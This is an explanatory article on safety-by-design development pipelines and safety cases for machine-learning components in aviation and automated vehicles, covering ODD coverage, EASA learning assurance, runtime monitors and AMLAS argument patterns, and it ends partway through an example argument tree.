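# Safety-by-design pipelines for AI systems and the role of coverage in the safety case

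## What a safety case is and what coverage means

In a safety-by-design pipeline for machine learning systems, every stage of development, from the statement of intended use to monitoring in service, produces evidence about safety. Developers assemble that evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. One kind of evidence is coverage, which measures how fully the system's data and tests span the conditions it should handle, such as different weather, light or traffic. The approach is used in fields such as aviation, road transport, rail and medicine, where a wrong output can be fatal.

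"Safe enough" has a fairly exact meaning in these fields. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of a harm's frequency and severity. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context, and a system is safe when its risk is below that level. No system has zero risk, but commercial jets come close. In 2022 their fatality risk was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

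### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases grew out of industrial disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, which led to calls for an explicit argument that such installations were safe. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as an argument and evidence that together make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe in its intended application and surroundings. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary entry *safety case* (2023) has a similar definition for automated vehicles, but uses "acceptably safe" instead of "safe". Under both definitions, a safety case applies to one use and one setting, so a safety case for a shuttle bus on a campus does not carry over to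 the same bus on a motorway.

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a safety-case approach as the foundation of these rules.

A few terms recur in every safety case. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. A safety requirement states what the system must do to keep the risk from a hazard tolerable. A claim is a statement about the system that the developers want a reviewer to accept, and evidence is what they offer to support it, such as test results, analyses, and inspection records. An argument step explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, establishes a larger claim. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it.

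Imagine a small automated shuttle bus with a camera and a neural network that detects pedestrians. A fragment of its safety case might run as follows:

- Claim: the detector meets its safety requirement, to find at least 99 of every 100 pedestrians within 40 metres, which limits the hazard of driving towards a person it has missed.
- Argument step: a detector that meets the requirement in each condition it will face also meets it overall.
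- Evidence: in tests under six combinations of light and weather, the detector missed fewer than 1 pedestrian in 100 in every combination.
- Assumption: the shuttle will face no other conditions, and the people in the test images resemble the people on its route.

A reviewer can challenge each line separately. Even if the test results are flawless, the claim may be false because the assumption fails on a foggy morning. And even if the claim is true, the shuttle is safe only if the brakes work and something deals with the pedestrians the detector misses. A full safety case combines many such fragments, often using standard argument patterns.

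### Why a learned component breaks the usual chain

Engineers of conventional aircraft software write a requirement, break it into more detailed ones, write code for each, and test the code against the requirement it came from. They also measure which parts of the code the tests have run, because code that no test has run may hide an error or serve no requirement. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that current aviation standards rely on this practice of specifying behaviour explicitly, tracing it through the design and verifying it with deterministic tests.

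A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from data. Developers don't write this behaviour themselves. They choose a network with many numerical weights, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes systems that reach their performance "by learning rather than design".

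Neural networks weaken every link of the chain. The requirement "detect pedestrians" cannot be broken down into rules about pixels, so the training examples specify the details instead. Engineers also cannot trace a particular weight to a particular requirement. The slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the SAE International and EUROCAE committee drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, list this gap among the reasons for a new standard. Coverage also stops being a useful measure of how thorough the tests are. Every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out.

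Repairing a network also differs from repairing conventional software. If a conventional routine fails in snow, a programmer can find the faulty branch, change it and run the tests again. A network's answer comes from all its weights together, so there is no faulty line to fix. The developers' main remedy is to add or correct training examples and retrain, which may also change how the network behaves in sunshine. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that similar inputs get consistent responses. But an engineer cannot tell what those responses will be by inspecting the network.

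The data therefore take over much of the role of a specification, and the National Academies observe that such a specification is always incomplete. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 different values, a number with more than 24,000 digits, so any data set samples only a tiny fraction of them. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the network's output for an input between two known examples should lie between the two known answers. A good average score can hide failures of this assumption. The National Academies describe a classifier for telling bears from dogs that had come to rely on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. They conclude that perception by machine learning will never be perfect and that designers of the surrounding system must plan for its errors.

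Regulators have responded by moving part of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. In its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps requirements-based methods for the system as a whole and adds "learning assurance" for the learned component, which it calls the AI/ML constituent. Learning assurance consists of planned, systematic actions to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements, performs adequately on unseen data and remains robust.

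### Building safety in, or testing for it at the end

According to Thomas Dietterich's talk *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), safety engineers begin with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which they are designing. They divide it into scenarios, look for the hazards in each, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and identify the risk that society will accept. For a lorry on a motorway, Dietterich puts that risk at one death in 100 million hours. The engineers then design the system to that level and check that it meets the safety requirements.

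In ordinary machine-learning practice, developers start by gathering as much data as they can from as many sources as possible, often data that other people collected for other purposes, and train on the result. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the data cover the whole ODD or that the model will meet a safety requirement. Learning theory gives only statistical guarantees, and only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Dietterich warns that the error can be arbitrarily large if the inputs in service concentrate in a region with little training data.

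Testing the finished model may not expose gaps in its data. Developers commonly set aside part of their data for testing, so if the data contains no snow, neither will the test set, and the model can still score well. In safety-by-design, developers first write down the operating conditions, then collect data to match them. This can also save money because, as the National Academies note, errors that surface late in development cost far more to fix than errors in the requirements. EASA's W-shaped process, which adds steps for data and training to the traditional development sequence, follows the same logic.

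Deliberate collection still leaves the spaces between the examples. Dietterich proposes checking the smoothness assumption directly. For a network $f$ and two neighbouring training examples $x_1$ and $x_2$, the check is to find the largest gap between the network's output and a straight line drawn between its outputs at the two examples:

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \left| f(\alpha x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2) - \big(\alpha f(x_1) + (1-\alpha) f(x_2)\big) \right|$$

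A small gap means that the network behaves predictably between the two examples. If the gap is large, developers can collect more examples. The idea suits inputs such as speed and altitude better than photographs, because the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, not a real scene. Dietterich cautions that the known methods for computing the bound may not scale, and that no single validation method is enough to ensure safety.

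The two approaches can be combined. A developer can train on every available image and still build the test set condition by condition. The model then benefits from the variety of the large collection, and the planned test set shows where the model fails.

### Two meanings of operational design domain

The term operational design domain (ODD) comes from the car industry but has a different meaning in aviation. In SAE International and ISO standards, it means the conditions that a whole automated driving system is designed for. EASA calls the whole system's conditions the operational domain (OD) and uses ODD only for those of the learned component. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025) point out this mismatch in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*. The car standards also use the term "operational domain", but for the set of all possible operating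 conditions.

EASA separates the two levels because a description of the whole system's conditions is usually too coarse to guide the choice of training data. Its ODD lists the learned component's operating parameters, with the range and distribution of each, and accounts for dependencies between them, such as when one parameter has a narrower range if another is high.

The shuttle's OD and the detector's ODD can each include conditions that the other leaves out. The shuttle's OD might include the number of passengers, which makes no difference to the camera. The detector's ODD might include heavy snow even if the shuttle's OD excludes it. Christensen and colleagues explain that a wider range of values gives the component more variety near its limits, which can improve its performance there. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which domain it refers to. Even if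 tests cover the detector's whole ODD, the whole shuttle may never have been tested with a full load on an icy hill.

### Coverage, completeness and representativeness

To measure coverage, engineers divide the ODD into cells, each a combination of parameter ranges. If the shuttle's developers consider only light (day or night) and weather (dry, rain or snow), there are six cells. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one image. The table compares three sets of 600 images with an invented pattern of use.

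| Cell | Share of shuttle's use | Dry days only | Equal numbers | In proportion to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 55% | 600 | 100 | 330 |
| Day, rain | 14% | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Day, snow | 1% | 0 | 100 | 6 |
| Night, dry | 24% | 0 | 100 | 144 |
| Night, rain | 5.5% | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Night, snow | 0.5% | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| Cells covered | | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The 600 images from dry days cover only one of the six cells, however good they are. The set with 100 images in each cell has full coverage, but a sixth of its images show snowy nights, which make up only one two-hundredth of the shuttle's use. It is therefore not representative. EASA calls a data set representative when its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs in actual use. The proportional set meets this definition but has only three images of snowy nights. It also needed planning, because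 a random sample of 200 images from the same pattern of use would contain no snowy nights more than a third of the time.

The choice of set changes the score. Suppose each image shows one pedestrian, and the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in five of the cells and 30% on snowy nights. The expected miss rate is 1.0% on the dry-day set, 5.8% on the equal set and 1.1% on the proportional set. Only the proportional set gives the rate that the shuttle's passengers would experience. But it has only three snowy-night images, so there is about a one-in-three chance that it would record no misses on snowy nights. The equal set would make the failure clear in the cell-by-cell results. A developer needs both the overall rate and the rate in each cell, and one set of 600 images does not supply both well.

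Completeness means that no relevant part of the ODD is missing from the data set. EASA calls a data set complete if it sufficiently covers the entire ODD for the intended application, and the project's data quality requirements define "sufficiently". The equal set covers all six cells but may still be incomplete. The grid has no cell for fog, so if the shuttle runs in fog, coverage stays at 100% even if the set contains no fog images. The same problem can occur within a cell, since a snow cell counts as covered even if all its images show light flurries.

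A test set can also reach full coverage with six images, one for each cell, even if the detector fails on all of them. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) count a cell as covered once a single test scenario falls inside it, and they call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. Their group, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), is developing a safety-by-design pipeline in which "demonstrating adequate coverage is one component of the safety argumentation".

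## The development pipeline, from intended use to operation

In aviation, the conventional sequence of requirements, code and tests has a V shape. Developers refine the requirements from the whole aircraft down to single items of software and hardware, then test from the items back up to the aircraft. Christensen and colleagues argue that this fixed order of tests suits machine learning poorly, because developers train, test and retrain a model many times before settling on one. EASA's W-shaped process adds a second V. In the first half of the W, developers train a model and test it on their computers. In the second half, they move the model to the hardware that will fly and test it there. Meanwhile, the conventional parts of the system go through an ordinary V.

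EASA sets numbered objectives for each stage and suggests ways to meet many of them. Developers begin with a plan for meeting the objectives, and the records from each stage show whether they succeeded.

| Stage | Starts from | Produces, as output and evidence | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Users' needs and plans for operation | Concept of operations, operational domain, safety assessment | A later stage reveals a new risk |
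| Requirements | System requirements, operational domain | Requirements for the learned component, its ODD and its data | Experts find a gap or a contradiction |
| Data management | ODD and data requirements | Training, validation and test sets, with a record of their origin | The data fall short of the requirements |
| Training | Training and validation sets | Trained model, training curves, validation scores | The validation scores are too low |
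| Verification of the trained model | Trained model, test set | Test results, final description of the model | The model fails a requirement |
| Implementation | Description of the verified model | Executable model for the target hardware | A conversion changes the model's behaviour |
| Verification on the hardware | Executable model, test set | Test results and a comparison with the trained model | The results differ by more than the tolerance |
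| Final check | Records of the earlier stages | Confirmation that verification is complete | The ODD, the data or the tests have a gap |

Christensen and colleagues describe how the company Daedalean, in a joint project with EASA, applied the process to a camera system that guides pilots towards a runway. The stages are easier to picture with a simplified, imaginary version, in which a neural network finds the runway in each camera image, a display marks the spot, and the pilot decides whether to land.

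### From intended use to requirements

The concept of operations describes who will use the system, for what purpose and how. For the runway detector, the concept might be that pilots of small aircraft use it in daylight, at paved runways, alongside their own view through the windscreen. The developers derive the operational domain from this description.

They also settle how much authority the system has. At EASA's Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, the system can choose and perform actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and people either monitor it remotely or play no part. The runway detector is a Level 1 system. A safety assessment then identifies what would happen if the detector failed, and the result determines how strictly the later objectives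 apply.

Next, the developers write requirements for the learned component, which EASA defines to include both the network and the conventional software that prepares the images and processes the network's output. The requirements cover function, performance, security and interfaces. They also cover the detection of inputs from outside the ODD and the recording of data in flight, so the developers have to plan for monitoring before they have a model.

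The detector's ODD includes parameters such as the brightness and contrast of the camera image and the blur caused by vibration. Subject matter experts review the parameters, their ranges and the dependencies between them. The developers write separate requirements for the data, which specify how annotators should label the images, how accurate the data must be, how fully the data must represent the ODD, and how the developers will trace every image to its origin.

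EASA allows developers to restrict the ODD during development to the region where the model performs well enough. If the runway detector does badly at dusk, its developers can collect more dusk images or drop dusk from the ODD. Dropping it takes less work, but aircraft will still sometimes arrive at dusk, so another part of the system has to recognise the condition and respond to it.

Some requirements emerge only later, from the data or the training. For example, the developers may discover that the network needs a minimum image brightness, which is not in the system requirements. EASA calls these derived requirements. Developers must pass them back to the people responsible for the safety assessment, who in this example would work out what happens if the image is too dark during a flight.

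### Data and training

The images for the runway detector might come from the developers' own flights, public collections, suppliers and simulators. Annotators mark the runway in each image, and engineers then clean and convert the files. EASA expects every such operation to be reproducible and the finished data set to be traceable to its source. It also lists errors to look for, including data from a single source, a development camera that differs from the one in service, and annotators' mistakes. Labelling mistakes are a particular problem in a test set because they can make a correct detection count as an error.

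The developers divide the images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights and the validation set to compare versions of the model while they are still changing it. They keep the test set for verification after training. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two. The test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added for situations such as flight at the edge of an aircraft's limits.

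Avoiding shared data points between datasets is only a minimum, because neighbouring video frames are separate data points that show almost the same scene. If one frame is used for training and the other for testing, the network can score well on a runway that was in effect already in its training data. Dividing the data by flight or airport would be safer than dividing it by frame. The developers also check whether each dataset is complete and representative, and these checks provide the first evidence of ODD coverage.

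Before training begins, the developers record the type of network, the learning algorithm, the method of setting the initial weights and the acceptable levels of error and robustness. Recording these levels in advance makes it harder to relax them after a disappointing result. EASA also asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the model can perform on unseen data than on its training data.

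The training algorithm then fits the network to the training set, and the developers score it on the validation set. If the score is too low, they change the settings or even the type of model and train again. They keep the training curves and the scores. They also need evidence that the training process is reproducible, because if each run produces a very different model, there is little reason to trust any one of them.

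### Testing the trained model

The developers now run the trained model on the test set for the first time. They measure its performance and run tests derived from its requirements. They check that small disturbances such as sensor noise do not greatly change its output (stability), and they check its robustness in adverse conditions such as snow or fog. Some tests use inputs from outside the ODD, and others use adversarial inputs, which testers construct to make the model fail. EASA also asks for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability, which shows how much the trained model would change if a few training images were replaced or mislabeled. The developers then feed the measured performance back into the safety assessment.

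If the model falls short, the developers return to the data or the training settings. EASA warns that this step may invalidate the test set and require a new, independent one. One reason is that the developers have learned from the failures. If the detector missed wet runways and they add pictures of wet runways to the training data, the old test set has helped shape the new model and is no longer independent of its development.

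Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an inadequate detector will pass by luck. Suppose the requirement allows the detector to miss 1% of runways, but the detector actually misses 1.5%, and the test set has 1,000 images with one runway in each. The detector will pass, with ten or fewer misses, about 12% of the time. If the developers retrain it ten times without improving it, and the ten versions make independent errors, the chance that at least one version passes is about 70%. A version that passed would have only about a 12% chance of passing again on 1,000 new images.

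A new test set can be expensive, since it may require more flights, airports and labelling. Developers therefore have a reason to reuse the old one, so a reviewer may want to ask how many versions they tested on it. EASA's requirements for version control and problem reporting should make it possible to answer. Developers can also plan for failed tests by collecting several test sets at the start and using them one at a time.

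### Moving the model to the aircraft

A model that has passed its tests on a development computer usually needs changes before it can be used in flight. The developers freeze its weights, remove parts needed only for training, and convert it to a format that the target hardware can run. They might also switch to fixed-point arithmetic, which is simpler for a small processor. The hardware imposes further requirements, including limits on memory and on how long the model may take to produce an answer. An aircraft approaching at 60 metres per second covers 30 metres in half a second, so a correct answer can arrive too late to be useful.

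At this stage, EASA permits only changes that keep the model's behaviour the same within stated tolerances. Pruning, which deletes some of a network's weights, can alter its answers, so it belongs in the training stage, where the developers can verify the altered model. Existing aviation standards cover much of the remaining software and hardware work, but EASA writes that graphics processors will need specific guidance. Their parts can interfere with one another in complex ways, and their timing can vary.

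The developers then run the test set again on the converted model and explain any difference from the earlier result. Even a different mathematical library can change a network's output slightly. Reusing the test set is reasonable here because the main aim is to check whether the two models agree, but it becomes a problem again if a bad result leads to retraining. Next, the developers repeat the stability and robustness tests, test the whole learned component on the target hardware, and finally connect it to the real sensors and neighbouring systems.

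EASA calls the final check "verification of verification". The developers confirm that their test procedures and results were correct, that they have justified every discrepancy, and that the tests cover each requirement and the whole ODD. They also reconsider whether they defined the ODD properly, although they can still overlook a condition, as with fog in the shuttle's grid. EASA advises against leaving all these checks to the end, because a gap in the data is easier to fix before the model is on the hardware. The developers then use conventional methods to verify the component's requirements in the complete system.

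### Runtime monitors and fallbacks

The evidence from the pipeline applies only within the ODD, but an aircraft can leave the ODD at any moment. EASA therefore asks for runtime monitors, which check during operation whether the component is still working under conditions the evidence covers. It asks for checks on the component's inputs, its outputs and its confidence in those outputs.

Some input checks are simple comparisons. If the ODD for the runway detector covers altitudes from 50 to 500 metres, a conventional program can read the altimeter and report when the aircraft is outside that range. Fog, glare and a dirty lens are harder to check because no single instrument measures them. An out-of-distribution detector handles such cases by estimating how much an image differs from the training data. The joint project between Daedalean and EASA examined this method, along with predicting uncertainty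 and tracking results over time.

Tracking the runway's position across frames helps with the output check. A runway does not move, so if its calculated position jumps sideways by 40 metres between two frames, at least one of the two positions is wrong. A confidence check stops the display from showing a result if the component's estimated uncertainty is above a set limit. Neither check is enough alone, because a network can make the same error in every frame and can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

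EASA wants developers to monitor the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. Suppose the designers expected 5% of landings to take place in light rain, but 40% do in service. Every image is inside the ODD, so range checks will not flag the change. The detector's overall error rate may still be much higher than predicted from the tests. Such a shift can be detected only over many flights.

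A monitor reduces risk only if detecting a problem leads to a safe response. For the runway detector, the system could remove the marker from the display and alert the pilot, who continues by eye or abandons the landing. A Level 2 system already steering the aircraft has to hand over early enough for the pilot to understand the situation and take control. If no person is involved, another automatic function has to take over, and if the camera is the problem, that function must not depend on it. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) stresses that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, alerts and a workable means of recovery.

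Suppose a detector handles 10,000 approaches, 200 of them in fog, which is outside its ODD. It marks the wrong place on 1% of clear approaches and 30% of foggy ones. Without a monitor, it makes 158 errors, 98 in clear weather and 60 in fog. A monitor is then added that catches 95% of the foggy approaches and fires by mistake on 3% of the clear ones. If the false alarms are unrelated to the detector's errors, about 98 errors remain, 3 of them in fog.

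The monitor has almost eliminated the errors outside the ODD but barely affected those inside it, which the developers have to limit through better training and checks on the output. However, 294 of the monitor's 484 alarms are false, and pilots may start to ignore alarms that are wrong three times in five. A stricter monitor would detect more fog but usually raise more false alarms, so choosing its threshold is a safety decision, and the developers need to test the monitor as thoroughly as the network.

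Monitors also change the assumptions behind a safety case. If the shuttle had a monitor, its developers would no longer have to assume that it will face only the six tested conditions. They could instead claim that it recognises other conditions and stops in time. That claim is more believable, but it needs its own evidence, including tests in fog and measurements of the stopping distance.

### Operation and re-release

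Monitoring produces data that can improve the next version. EASA asks for recordings that start before or when the system does and continue for as long as it operates. Airlines and other operators can use them to check whether crews are using the system safely. The developers look for drift, a gradual change in the inputs away from those they designed for. After an accident, investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and see whether communication between the system and its user broke down.

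Christensen and colleagues, at DLR, argue that the W-shaped process does not connect these data closely enough to development. Their proposed pipeline extends the W at both ends. It starts with an explicit concept of operations, written with all stakeholders, and adds an operations phase whose results feed back into development. This is modeled on DevOps, a commercial software practice in which development and operations teams work closely together and release frequent updates.

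The concept of operations fixes the high-level requirements so that subsystems built by separate teams fit together. Each subsystem also has more detailed requirements, which can change as the work proceeds. Once the system is in service, monitoring data can lead the developers to re-evaluate the learned component or the whole architecture. They then go through the pipeline again and release an improved version.

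In the runway example, recordings might show that the monitor fires unusually often at one airport, which has a pale concrete runway. The developers could collect images there, widen the ODD, retrain the network and test it. Until they release the new version, the model in the aircraft does not change.

EASA already refers to a concept of operations, and its guidance covers drift and the continuous assessment of safety. DLR's main contribution is to make these stages of one process, with a defined route from a problem in service to a changed requirement. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that DevOps does not fully fit aviation, and describe its full integration as an area of ongoing research. Developers can repeatedly update software but not an aircraft's hardware, and a changeable list of requirements is hard to reconcile with certification.

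Releasing a new version doesn't always require repeating the whole pipeline. EASA's guidance on reusing models shows which objectives apply again after different kinds of change. If a developer wants to use an approved function at another airport, the objectives for data, training and testing apply again, but the network's architecture can stay the same. If only the processor changes, the data and training evidence carry over, and the remaining work is mostly implementation and verification on the new hardware. Even so, the weekly updates common in web software look unrealistic for a safety-related model. A new version may also need a new test set.

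### What the guidance excludes and what critics dispute

EASA's 2024 guidance mainly covers supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. It includes some initial objectives for unsupervised learning, where the examples have no labels, and leaves reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, to a later edition. It excludes online learning, in which a model keeps changing during operation. Developers test a frozen version of the model, and the results would provide little evidence about a model that had since changed its own weights.

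Aviation grades software and hardware from level A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept no learned component that contains items at levels A or B, and it limits unsupervised learning to level D. In conventional systems, designers can sometimes assign a lower level to an item because another, independent item backs it up. EASA does not yet allow this reduction inside a learned component, but it plans to revisit the restriction as experience grows.

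A runway detector that only advises a pilot might therefore qualify for approval, depending on the safety assessment, but a network that lands an airliner without help would not. For now, the pipeline is a way to approve useful but less critical functions, and its record with them will influence how soon EASA considers more critical ones.

Critics accept the general process but doubt some of its objectives. Christensen and colleagues report the complaint that developers can verify some objectives only empirically, and that others are "outright impossible to verify". The first problem is not very damaging, because engineers already verify many properties of conventional aircraft by testing them, and empirical results can be strong evidence if the tests are well chosen. An objective that nobody can meet is more serious, because an honest developer would never gain approval, while a less honest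 one might present weak evidence as sufficient.

EASA concedes that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of the objectives. Theoretical generalisation bounds for large neural networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. Formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, appear limited to small regions around particular inputs. EASA's framework therefore includes separate measures to reduce the risk that remains when developers cannot fully meet the objectives. The ban on levels A and B limits the harm if those measures fail.

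EASA also managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find concrete ways to meet the learning assurance objectives. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the partners as Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. They worked on speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and the visual inspection of aircraft. According to Christensen and colleagues, the project found it hard to define the operational domain, because judging completeness and representativeness requires knowing the true extent and distribution of the conditions. It also found that the publicly available tools were not ready for practical use.

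The difficulty extends beyond Europe. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), evaluates current verification methods and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

### The state of the rules in December 2026

The 2024 concept paper is guidance, not law, although EASA can refer to it when certifying a particular project. EASA published its first proposal for formal rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA wrote in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, the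 same scope as the 2024 guidance.

The proposal does not yet cover how the specifications apply to aircraft design, air traffic control or other fields. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the specifications to the existing rules in each field. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that the consultation on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments or the second proposal.

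The guidance has meanwhile moved ahead of the rules. EASA's proposed third issue of the concept paper, released on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and Level 3 systems. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and described this issue as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, created in 2019, is still drafting ED-324 (called ARP6983 by SAE International), its standard for the same development work. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025, when slides from the two organisations gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial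 Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The delay matters to developers because EASA expects to use progress on the standard to complete its list of acceptable methods. A company that starts a project before publication has to work from the concept paper and a draft, and may have to revise its plan. DLR designed its pipeline to be compatible with the committee's work, which reduces that risk but does not remove it. EUROCAE plans to publish further reports in June 2027, with supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning.

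## How the safety argument is built from the pipeline's results

The pipeline produces requirements, data records, training logs and test results. To turn these into a safety case, the developers have to state what each record shows and why it matters to safety. The University of York's method for doing this, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), runs alongside development in six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a stop-sign detector for an automated car.

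Each stage has an argument pattern, a template that developers complete with the stage's results for their system. The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. Separate boxes hold the assumptions, the justifications and the context in which a claim applies.

| AMLAS stage | Main claim in the argument pattern | What fills the blanks |
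|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment | Descriptions of the system, the component and the environment |
| 2. Requirements | The machine-learning requirements capture the safety requirements, and the model meets them | Expert reviews, simulations |
| 3. Data | The data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient | Justification of the data requirements, checks on the data |
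| 4. Learning | The development of the model was sound | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data that played no part in its development | Test results, formal proofs, justification of the test data |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements in the real system | Hardware checks, integration tests, log of assumptions |

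### The stop-sign example

The engineers start by considering what the car might do, rather than the network alone. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed, so they decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then estimate how many stop signs the car will encounter in that distance, how many video frames will show each sign, and how much room the car needs to stop.

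Paterson and colleagues derive three safety requirements from this analysis. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames where the sign is within 80 metres. The chance of reporting a sign that does not exist must be below 1% in each frame, because unexpected braking can cause a rear-end collision. The detector must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, so that the car does not obey a sign meant for another road.

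These requirements would apply to any detector, learned or not. In the second stage, the developers translate them into targets for a network. The example uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of signs found, the share of detections that are correct and the accuracy of the positions. The score for stop signs must be at least 0.90 across stated ranges of six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign.

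The translation of a safety requirement into a score threshold can go wrong. A detector that reports no false signs but finds only 92% of the real ones would score about 0.92 and pass, although the safety requirement was 95%. AMLAS therefore treats the translation as a claim that needs its own evidence, such as an expert review or a simulation of a system that meets the new requirements. Here the developers would need a higher threshold or a separate limit on missed signs.

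### Requirements for the data

The third stage sets four kinds of requirement for the data:

- Relevance: the data resemble what the component will receive in use. In the example, the images must be like those from the car's own camera and show signs found on UK roads.
- Completeness: the data include all the features of concern. There must be images for every viable combination of the six features.
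- Accuracy: errors in collecting, processing and labelling the data stay within acceptable limits. Each labelled box must contain the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it.
- Balance: each class has enough examples. There must be equal numbers of images of every sign in the Highway Code.

A real collection is unlikely to meet all four at first. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that do not exist in the UK. They merge some rare wildlife warnings into a single class and discard surplus speed-limit signs. They also generate synthetic images of heavy rain because the collection has too few.

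Completeness requires full coverage. The six features have three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations before the developers exclude any that cannot occur. Balance can conflict with representativeness, as it did in the shuttle's set with equal numbers of images.

### From training to the road

In the fourth stage, the developers train many candidate networks and test them on data reserved for internal use. If several meet the requirements, the developers choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false reports. They log each decision and its reason as evidence that the development was sound.

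Testers then verify the chosen model on data that its developers have not seen. Under AMLAS, they concentrate on difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, and the data need not be complete or balanced. EASA, by contrast, expects the tests to cover the whole ODD. Concentrating on hard cases should reveal more failures per image, but people may misjudge which cases are hard for a network. A broad test set with extra images of hard cases would reduce that risk.

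The testers can also use formal verification. In the example, they use the tool DeepCert to find how much simulated fog the network tolerates in each test image, and the detector stops meeting its requirement above a fog level of 0.5. If normal operation stays below that level, the developers can argue that the detector is robust enough to fog. Such proofs take a lot of computation, and current methods cannot handle many of the large networks used in industry.

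In the last stage, the developers install the detector in the car and repeat the verification tests on the car's computer. They also plan how to monitor the detector and the assumptions behind its safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues describe an AMLAS project on a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During clinical use, the team discovered a hazard that the designers had missed, in which the system classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue on its map. The team then had to revisit its hazard analysis.

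Other teams have applied AMLAS to a sepsis treatment recommender, an emergency brake for cars and a wildfire alert. These projects show that developers can follow the method, but not that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it, and one of their open questions is how to justify the four data requirements from a safety perspective. For instance, the example requires images of every viable combination of features but does not establish how many each combination needs.

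### Where coverage enters the argument

The patterns combine into one large tree. The simplified version below follows the stop-sign example, with invented test results and a test set that covers the whole ODD, as EASA expects. Coverage appears in the tree in three places.

- Claim: the detector meets its safety requirements for stop signs in its ODD. **Coverage limits where this claim applies.** If the data and tests have not reached a condition, the developers must fill the gap, exclude the condition from the ODD or justify the claim there in another way.
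  - The machine-learning requirements capture the safety requirements. The evidence is an expert review.
  - The training data are adequate.
    - They are relevant, accurate and balanced. The evidence is a comparison of cameras, a check of the labels and a count of each sign.
    - They are complete. The evidence is that every viable combination of features has images. **Coverage supports the adequacy of the training data.**
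  - The trained network meets the machine-learning requirements.
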